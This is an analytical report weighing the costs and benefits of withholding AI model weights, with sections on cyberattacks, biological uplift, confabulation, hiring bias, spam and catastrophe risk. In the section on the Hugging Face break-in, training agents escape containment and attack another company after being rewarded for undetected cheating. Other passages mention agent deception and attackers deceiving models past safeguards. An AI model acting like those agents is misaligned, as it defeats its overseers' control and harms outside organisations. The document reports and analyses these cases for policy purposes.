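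Some specialists doubted from the start that Mythos needed such care. In June Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but "not the unbeatable cyber God" of its reputation (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). If other companies' models could find many of the same flaws, limiting Mythos bought less time than the comparison with GLM-5.3 suggests. But Stamos also thought Mythos was especially good at writing working attacks, and GLM-5.3 came close to it at that skill in August.

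### What happened after the weights were public

On 6 October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold Mythos made famous, and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month later. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. He expected that there would have been more break-ins, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a step change. He noted that people who warned about current open models had made a prediction that events could disprove.

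Two weeks later, there was a series of disclosures that security specialists named "Black October". The most alarming concerned an attack on PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language outsiders can identify. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, researchers had suggested such an attack in 2004 but could not make it work. In 2026 the security company Calif made it work with OpenAI's models, and Google-owned Wiz did so with Google's. The PHP Foundation published a fix on 21 October. By then details had leaked, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions.

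Few of the attempts worked. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes one campaign that took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, two of them at an organisation affiliated with the US government. Investigators found signs of AI tools on the attacker's machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. Wiz had seen no complete, successful attack on its customers' systems.

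A small test by the same security company suggests one reason why. Each PHP server is set up differently, so an attack that works on one usually has to be adapted for another. In Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a researcher gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a new test server. Claude Mythos 5.1 took about three and a half hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol took just over six. GLM-5.3 made partial progress but had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and open models from Moonshot and DeepSeek failed at the first step. One exercise against one server is weak evidence, but the result fits the British institute's finding that open models lag further on long attacks. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow, while some servers will stay unrepaired for months or years.

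Other reports that month described AI-assisted crime on a larger scale. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* cites a Reuters report that one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and a Microsoft announcement that a hacker had used an AI tool in attacks aimed at hundreds of organisations. These cases are evidence against releasing weights only if investigators establish that the attackers relied on open models.

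Lambert (2026) revisited his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, but was "nervous". He cited an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so he thinks finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. He also conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a long, expensive overhaul of how companies maintain software.

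His original claim has held up fairly well in the narrow sense that nobody has publicly traced a disaster to GLM-5.3. It is weaker as a forecast, because two months is a short time for criminals to learn to use a new tool, and victims don't always know which model an attacker used or admit that they were attacked.

### Misuse of closed models

Attackers also use closed models. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) relays a report by The Information that hackers had largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America. They used models from Anthropic, which are closed, as well as models from Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its leading models, and SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. They got past some of the safeguards by deceiving the models.

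The case gives some support to each side. Keeping the weights private didn't stop the attackers from using Anthropic's model. Anthropic can close the attackers' accounts, while Moonshot can't cut off anyone who has downloaded its model, but closing accounts helps much less when the attackers can switch to two other companies' models.

Restricting a model to defenders also doesn't guarantee that their discoveries stay with them. People with privileged access to closed models found the PHP attack, but anyone could use it once the details leaked. Sundararajan adds that volunteers did much of the repair work, and that the fix did not at first cover older versions of PHP. Closed models speed up discovery, so such races between repairers and attackers will probably become more common even if nobody publishes any more weights.

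A commentary in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends strengthening security across governments and companies to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The advice is sound, but withholding weights can still help, because strengthening security takes time and withholding is one way to gain it. The delay would be wasted only if governments treated it as a substitute for strengthening security.

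### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI held all the weights. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, explains how it happened. OpenAI was running thousands of copies of a model on long tasks and training it to repeat whatever had led to success. Some copies escaped their closed environment into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI detected two such escapes and thought it had fixed the problem, but in a third the agents went on to Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

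Saxe didn't find this surprising. He says that Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and the British institute had all had comparable incidents in the previous year or so, and that the industry had failed to take basic precautions. An article in Breakthrough Journal argues that the agents had no will of their own and were repeating tactics that had worked before, many of them borrowed from human hackers. According to the article, training had rewarded undetected cheating, the agents faced impossible tasks with almost unlimited computing power, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its products.

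The writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, also argue that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale with reasonable safeguards. Both accounts could be true. Whether or not the agents had goals of their own, keeping the weights private did not stop them from attacking another company, and better containment probably would have.

Private weights did make the aftermath simpler for OpenAI, which ran every copy of the model and could stop them all. Hugging Face's investigators had to turn to open-weight models when closed ones refused to help. To avoid this, the company would have needed to apply for special access before it knew there was anything to investigate.

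The Straits Times reports that Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, hidden failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, many of which are open. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as some agents at American companies had. This may be partly because the American companies train the most capable models and give them the most computing power. It may also be because these companies investigate and publish what goes wrong, while someone running a downloaded model doesn't have to tell anybody.

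### How much a model adds to a biological attack

Cyberattacks can cost a great deal of money, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people, but engineered disease is the more familiar example of how millions could die.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested in a laboratory whether AI models help beginners more than the internet does. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet without them, and gave them a series of tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

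With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The researchers therefore also pooled the results of the separate tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 times to 2.62 times, so the models might have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably. The researchers made this calculation after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison fixed beforehand. AI users did tend to get further through the intermediate steps, even when they failed to finish.

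In the same period, Amodei reported that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. The trial's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling, though the two estimates measure different things.

The trial ran from June to August 2025. Even models with public weights have probably overtaken the ones the novices used, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025. Newer models can also work on a problem for much longer without help, though that is less useful to a beginner who struggles with handling cells and liquids. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the most important number in the argument about biological weapons is more than a year old.

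The trial shows that good answers to biology questions don't readily turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. It is weaker evidence about people who already have some training. They might need only a little help to do something they could not do alone, and they are probably the more dangerous group.

If a future trial found a large effect, a lag of four to seven months would not be much protection, given how long vaccines take. Withholding weights would make much difference only if every developer near the frontier, including the Chinese companies that now publish the best open weights, held back models with such abilities for years.

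### Catastrophe and extinction

So far the evidence concerns harms well short of a catastrophe. The attacks of 2026 exposed data and disrupted companies, and no investigator has blamed an AI model for mass deaths. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and his co-authors published on 15 October 2026, treats a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as something that has yet to happen. They note that leading developers and the British and American testing bodies now consider such an attack credible, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. This expert judgement is a reason to take the danger seriously, but nobody has observed such an attack, so any estimate of the danger's size should be treated with caution.

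Human extinction has never happened, and no trial or incident report could measure how likely it is. Researchers can only work out what it would take and whether AI could supply it. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried this in 2025, according to the Breakthrough Journal article. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. It thought extinction by deliberately heating the climate was plausible if an AI could secretly produce enough of some extremely potent greenhouse gases.

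The Breakthrough writers can't see why an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could not use it to build more warheads. They also think extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, since a nuclear war that left some survivors would still be unthinkable.

Neither the nuclear nor the climate scenario depends much on whether the public can download a model. Governments already have the warheads, and a person who downloads GLM-5.3 would still lack the chemical factories that the climate scenario requires. Publishing weights would matter to the climate scenario only if the model could acquire those factories by itself, and a closed model that escaped from its developer could then do the same.

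## What closing a model does to confabulation, bias and spam

Withholding a model's weights also affects harms that AI systems already cause. It gives the developer more control over the model but reduces outside scrutiny, and which effect matters more depends on the harm.

### Confabulation

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, traces confabulation to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles a very large collection of documents. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but it can't infer a person's birthday from patterns. If it has seen the birthday only once, or never, it can still produce a date that looks right.

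To make this precise, the researchers compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. The model itself acts as the judge, and a statement counts as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − V/E − δ

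V is the number of valid statements the model could make, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. δ is usually small after pretraining. V/E is also small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model can't tell right dates from wrong ones at all, it gets half the test wrong, and the formula implies that nearly all the birthdays it states will be false.

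If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if every document is accurate.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests on which developers compete discourage it. Most award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The people who rate answers during training add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

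As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from guessing, so it should decline to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a more pessimistic proof, by Xu and colleagues, that no language model can avoid confabulation on every possible question. The two results are compatible if a model can avoid many errors by answering fewer questions.

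Models confabulate whether or not their weights are private. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, whose weights are private, and DeepSeek and Llama, whose weights are open, for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without letting them search the web. All three invented a title and gave the wrong year.

One of the largest tests of confabulation in ordinary use is the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

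That headline figure covers much more than confabulation, since the largest category was poor sourcing (31%). The 20% figure for significant inaccuracy is a closer measure, but it includes outdated facts, such as an answer, given a month after Pope Francis died, that he was still in office. Quotations give a cleaner measure. Among 1,053 answers that quoted somebody directly, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed to their union and the city council remarks that the BBC could not find anywhere.

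The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also told the assistants to use their reporting where possible, which may have caused sourcing errors that ordinary questions would not. All four assistants were services run by companies, so the results can't show whether open models do better or worse.

They do show that a company can improve its service quickly. The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and on its own questions the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough, because the BBC changed the method slightly and had used paid versions of some assistants in the first test.

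Newer tests suggest that a chatbot's factual accuracy depends a great deal on which company makes it. In 2026 Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about politics, health and foreign affairs to four closed chatbots. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Four closed services would not differ this much if keeping the weights private were enough to control confabulation.

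Open and closed models also made similar mistakes in a British test. From mid-July 2026, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed, with reliable answers to many questions. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists some of the errors. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave an asylum seeker's weekly allowance as £8.86, a figure more than a year out of date.

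Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, keeps the best-known tally of harm from confabulation, a database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI system had invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company blog that checked the database.

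More lawyers now use models and judges know what to look for, so a threefold rise in less than ten months doesn't mean that models became three times less reliable. Charlotin counts only cases in which a court noticed and wrote about the problem, so the true number of invented citations is higher. The database often lists the tool the lawyer used, but nobody can calculate error rates from these entries or compare open models with closed ones without knowing how many lawyers use each tool.

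Giving a model access to real documents reduces confabulation but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools that look up sources before answering still confabulated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools are sold to professionals who can check the results, but most people don't check. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a survey of 27 countries in which only 4% of people said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source.

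Closing a model has little effect on how often it confabulates, but it affects who can do something about it. A company can replace a faulty closed model for all its users, whereas people who have downloaded an open one may keep using it for years. However, researchers who have the weights can examine the model's internal activity. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this activity carries signals about whether a statement is accurate, and researchers can use those signals to build a warning. Without the weights, an outsider can still detect some confabulations by asking the same question several times and looking for contradictions.

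The improvement that Kalai and colleagues want most doesn't depend on whether models are open or closed. The people who run the main tests could change the scoring now, and developers of both kinds of model would have a reason to train for the new scoring.

### Bias in hiring

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can pick up the associations that lead employers to treat applicants differently. Later training may reduce or reverse those associations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with a method that economists use on human employers. It paired fictitious candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, acting as a hiring manager for about 6,000 real American job advertisements and answering only "yes" or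 "no" to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. That gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points found among human employers in a large field experiment at American companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women.

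The panel happens to contain seven models with public weights and seven without. In the table, a positive gap indicates a preference for White or male names, and a negative gap indicates a preference for Black or female names.

| | Range of race gaps, in points | Race gaps significant at the 1% level | Range of gender gaps, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | −3.01 to −0.16 | 5 of 7 | −2.12 to −0.18 |
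| Closed models | −0.70 to +2.12 | 3 of 7 | −5.80 to +1.92 (six models) |

Neither open nor closed models are consistently fairer. Open models from 2024 onwards have larger race gaps on average than closed ones from the same years, but a closed model, Claude 3 Haiku, has the largest gender gap in the study, at 5.80 points in favour of women. Anthropic's later Claude Haiku 4.5 has a gender gap of 0.41 points.

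An average gap near zero can also hide a problem. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but its race gap was only 0.16 points because the differences went in both directions and almost cancelled out. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name is still harmed, even if someone else gains one for the same reason.

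*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a different audit, reports much less reassuring results. It covers six open models and varies the wording of the job advertisement. Assertive language lowered the scores models gave women, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Language that hints at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76.

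The two audits may not contradict each other. Gao and colleagues signalled race through names alone, while the audit of open models explicitly labelled the candidate's group, and that label was the main cause of the difference. Employers' systems usually receive names, but they may also receive photographs, clubs and languages. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) states in its subtitle that effects of the test itself can rival the bias it is meant to measure. These two results illustrate this, and a company could choose the audit that suits it.

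### Who can inspect a hiring system

The audit of open models also included a test that a customer of a closed service could not repeat. The researchers used the numbers with which the models represent words to measure whether words for men and women lie closer to some ideas than to others. They found strong associations, which suggests that the bias in the scores comes partly from the models themselves and not only from the prompt.

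Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send questions to a model and read the answers. An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that produce bad behaviour, trace a biased answer to its causes inside the model, and fine-tune the model to see what further training brings out. They also want auditors to see documents about training data and internal tests, which open weights alone don't provide.

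None of this requires developers to publish their weights. A company could let auditors work on its premises or through a restricted connection that allows them to examine the model but not copy it.

Black-box audits are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and points out that it works for any kind of system, shows how the system actually behaves, and carries less risk than stronger access. Gao and colleagues found the reversal of the race gap using only the services that companies sell, but they could not establish its cause. They suspect changes in post-training, which only the companies can check for closed models.

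Job applicants usually don't have even black-box access, because they never see the system that screens them. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of recruitment software, in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that use Workday, and that its software repeatedly screened him out because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to have the case dismissed, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

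The judge let claims proceed under California's employment law and the federal disability law, including for applicants outside California. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The plaintiffs also argue that the software uses indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday calls the claims false and says its tools look only at qualifications and that employers make the decisions.

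Lawyers at Duane Morris stress in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the order is not a finding that Workday discriminated. But the case could force the company to disclose how its screening works, three years after Mobley first complained. If applicants or their lawyers could have tested the software at the start, they might have learned much sooner whether he was right.

Publishing a language model's weights would not have solved Mobley's problem. A recruitment system also includes the employer's requirements, the company's own data, the instructions to the model and a cut-off score, and any of these can cause discrimination. An applicant needs access to the whole system as the employer uses it. Open weights would help a researcher study one component, but an employer could still keep the rest secret.

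A closed developer can correct a bias for all its customers, while copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which had the three-point gap in favour of Black names, remain on the machines of people who downloaded them. Those people can fine-tune the model to remove the gap if they know about it, but nobody can make them. On balance, closure probably makes bias harder to find and explain, but somewhat easier to fix once the developer decides to. Companies could make bias much easier to find and explain by giving independent auditors access, but the auditors would then depend on the companies' permission.

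### Spam and fraud

Fraudsters used to have to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and studying a few victims closely enough to write something convincing. Language models make convincing messages cheap to write. At the prices Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023, drafting 10,000 tailored emails would have cost between $20 and $600.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial with real recipients. The researchers compared ordinary scam emails from online collections with emails by human experts, emails that an AI system produced on its own, and AI emails that a person then improved:

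| Who wrote the email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The trial had only about 100 participants, and it measured clicks on a link rather than money lost. It also left out the spam filters that stop many such emails. Still, the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to dismiss, and the researchers concluded that models raise attackers' incentives much more than they help defenders.

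The share of real spam that machines write is harder to measure. Barracuda, an email-filtering company, estimated in 2025 with academic researchers that AI had produced about half of the spam it detected that April. The estimate was only about 14% for the more targeted messages in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or manager to obtain a payment. These figures come from a detector trained on emails sent before ChatGPT existed, so it may misclassify human writing as AI-written if people's writing has changed since then. The estimate also doesn't show which model produced each message, so nobody can calculate how much spam would disappear if open models were unavailable.

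A closed developer can reduce fraud by refusing requests and watching for suspicious customers. Refusal has limits because a single fraudulent email often looks innocent. A request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice may come from a supplier or from someone pretending to be one. Criminals can also divide a task into harmless-looking parts. *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023) describes how a series of prompts to commercial chatbots could produce a phishing website, a fake page that collects people's passwords.

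Watching customers works better because the developer sees more than one message. Ten thousand reminders about unpaid invoices, for companies in forty countries, from a day-old account, are much easier to recognise as fraud than a single one. A detector from the 2023 research is meant to catch malicious prompts early, before the fake page is finished. It is useful only if someone other than the criminal runs the model, because anyone running a downloaded copy can leave the detector out.

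Once it has found a fraudster, a closed developer can:

- close the account and any others that share its payment details;
- warn other companies or the police;
- use the messages to improve its filters.

It can't recall the emails the fraudster has already sent, or stop him from opening an account under another name or with another company.

The main limit on what closure can do about spam is that fraudsters can also use open models. AI systems already matched human experts in the 2024 trial, and the best open models trail closed ones by only months, so a spammer doesn't need the newest closed model to write fluent, personal emails. Withholding the next model would barely change the supply of such emails, unless it brought a new ability, such as keeping up a convincing conversation with thousands of victims for weeks.

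Closing models would have limited spam most when few people had access to a model that could write well. OpenAI had that chance with GPT-2, and withheld the full version partly because of concerns about spam. A developer has a similar chance today if its model is clearly more useful for fraud than any open model, but the benefit lasts only until an open model matches it. Withholding a model gives defenders against hacking a similar temporary delay.

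The case for closure is stronger where open models give criminals something they can't easily get from a service, as Kapoor and colleagues found with sexual images made without the subject's consent. Those images are harming people now, so someone who wants governments to put present harms first has a reason to oppose the release of some models, even without considering the risk of extinction.

### Present harms on both sides of the argument

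Critics of extinction talk often write as if concern for present harms naturally favors open models. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, feared that alarm about the future would lead companies to lock models down and leave existing faults unrepaired. Their argument fits bias well, because applicants and auditors need to inspect systems that companies would prefer to hide, but it fits fraud badly, because the lack of supervision that auditors find convenient also helps fraudsters.

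A legislator who cared only about present harms would still have to choose which victims to put first. Publishing the weights of a strong image generator might help researchers find out why it draws most doctors as men, but it might also help an abuser make fake pictures of a former girlfriend. The first effect is a reason to publish the weights, and the second is a reason to withhold them.

Access for auditors could reduce the conflict, because a company can let researchers inspect a model while still banning fraudsters. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was now broad agreement that AI companies should accept independent auditors with access to their systems. He also said he did not want people embedded within the companies to do the job. The charity agrees, but adds that recognising the need for scrutiny is not the same as providing it. Limiting access to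 a few chosen auditors would also exclude many people who find faults in open models without asking permission, including some a company would rather keep out.

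## Weighing an uncertain catastrophe against harms that are certain

Researchers can at least estimate how many job applicants already lose interviews because of their names. Nobody can do the same for the victims of an extinction that hasn't happened, but someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights still needs a way to compare the two harms.

### The bigger the loss, the lower the bar

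Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, offers the rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) is partly a reply to the *Nature* editorial against doomsday talk. Price thinks educated people forget the rule because it has no slogan like "correlation is not causation", so he offers his title as one.

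Some institutions already work this way, and Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one could kill them. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both, who carries the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse.

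His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the elastic seals (O-rings) in its booster rockets, warned six months before the launch that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they spent hours arguing for a delay. Thiokol's managers first agreed, then overruled them after NASA officials objected. The shuttle exploded on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

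NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of a space shuttle disaster, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights, a rate far closer to the engineers' estimate.

Price wants a stricter standard for AI, since eight billion lives are at stake instead of seven. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens humanity. A critic who wants to set the danger aside must therefore be very sure that it is smaller than that. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure that AI won't kill everyone, though he doesn't claim that it will.

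The aviation figure is hard to apply to AI because it is a risk per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. One in ten million per model, per year and per century are very different standards. *Challenger* also makes the rule look better than it is, since people remember the case because the engineers were right. A fair test would also count the warnings that came to nothing. The engineers knew that seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm. Price grants that AI experts are further from the thing they fear, because nobody was about to launch a human-level AI.

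A familiar objection, called Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny chances of enormous losses always count, anyone can rule out any action by describing a big enough disaster. Price considers this reasonable and gives two answers. The first is that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, so a stranger's made-up threat counts for little. The second is that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the problem doesn't arise, though this works only if those probabilities are credible.

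### Guesses that look like measurements

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they are worth very little to a government. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no similar cases. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people could build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
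- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid from physics and from thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.
- **Judgement.** Without cases or a theory, a forecaster can only guess.

Guesses at the risk differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong track records spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures very close to zero.

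Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record is a poor guide to whether to trust them on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. The first reports it, while the second never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would come out ahead, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. Someone who habitually rated one-in-a-million dangers as one-in-a-hundred would therefore look as good as a perfect forecaster.

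They conclude that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on such numbers, and give restrictions on open models as an example of a policy that hurts some people more than others. So they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict something, while Price puts it on whoever wants to dismiss a danger. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Price's rule is about which dangers deserve attention, and a government can pay for research on AI takeover without restricting what anyone publishes. Price asks for a research community that works on near and distant dangers together, and doesn't argue for closed models.

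Narayanan and Kapoor weaken their own case by adding that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but he wants those policies to do good if the risk is high as well.

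### What a four-month delay would be worth

A developer with a finished model can't put off the decision until better estimates arrive, because withholding the model in the meantime is also a choice. Price argues more generally that people managing risks have to work with rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

Here is how the arithmetic goes. Every input is invented:

- The disaster would kill all eight billion people alive.
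- Withholding the weights delays wide access to the model's abilities by four months, which is close to the lags that researchers have measured.
- Withholding costs the equivalent of 10,000 lives a year, for example because doctors and researchers in poor countries can't adapt the model.
- While the model is widely available, it adds a fixed chance of extinction each year, called the hazard.

The expected number of lives saved is 8 billion × the hazard × 4/12. The cost is 10,000 × 4/12, or about 3,300 lives.

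| Hazard per year (invented) | Expected lives saved by the delay | Cost of the delay in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 2.7 million | about 3,300 |
| 1.25 in a million | about 3,300 | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 270 | about 3,300 |

Withholding saves as many lives as it loses when the hazard is 10,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1.25 in a million a year. The length of the delay doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies both the lives saved and the lives lost. The threshold is very low, as Price would expect, but at one in ten million a year, the figure he takes from aviation, withholding loses more lives than it saves. A danger of that size can therefore deserve attention without justifying withholding.

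The hazard in this calculation is only the risk that withholding the weights removes. Suppose all AI together carries a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, but nearly all of that comes from systems inside the companies, which is where Scott Alexander expects a takeover to come from. If publishing the weights accounts for one ten-thousandth of the risk, the hazard is one in ten million a year, and withholding fails the test even though the total danger is alarming.

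In the 2022 tournament, the skilled forecasters' median was 0.38%, or about 49 in a million a year if spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100. With the invented cost above, withholding would then be worthwhile if it removed at least a fortieth of the risk while it lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly object that 0.38% is itself a guess. But people can debate the share of the risk that depends on public weights using evidence such as which models attackers used and whether they could have used another.

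The calculation assumes that defences will be ready by a fixed date. If none ever arrives, the delay only postpones the same danger by four months, which could overturn the result. Withholding could also add risk if it helped one company or government gain permanent power. The hazard should therefore be the risk with publication minus the risk without it, which could in principle be negative.

The figure of 10,000 lives has no better basis than the figure for the hazard. A real estimate would require measuring lost competition, lost privacy and undetected bias on the same scale as deaths, then subtracting the fraud that withholding models prevents.

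### Smaller disasters and future people

A November 2026 critique in Breakthrough Journal would change the first input. It argues that the AI safety debate has concentrated on far-fetched routes to extinction and neglected plausible catastrophes, above all those in which people use AI as a weapon. This is also a distraction argument, but the neglected harm is misuse rather than bias. The critique also calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the term both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions by hacking a website. That is a fair complaint about the word, but both events would still be dangerous.

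The break-even hazard is higher for a smaller disaster. If the disaster would kill 100 million people, withholding a model has to remove a risk of at least 0.01% a year to justify the same hypothetical harm. If it would kill a million, the risk removed has to be at least 1% a year, thousands of times the threshold for extinction. Someone who ignores extinction therefore needs much better evidence before closing a model, but is also far more likely to get it, for example from laboratory trials.

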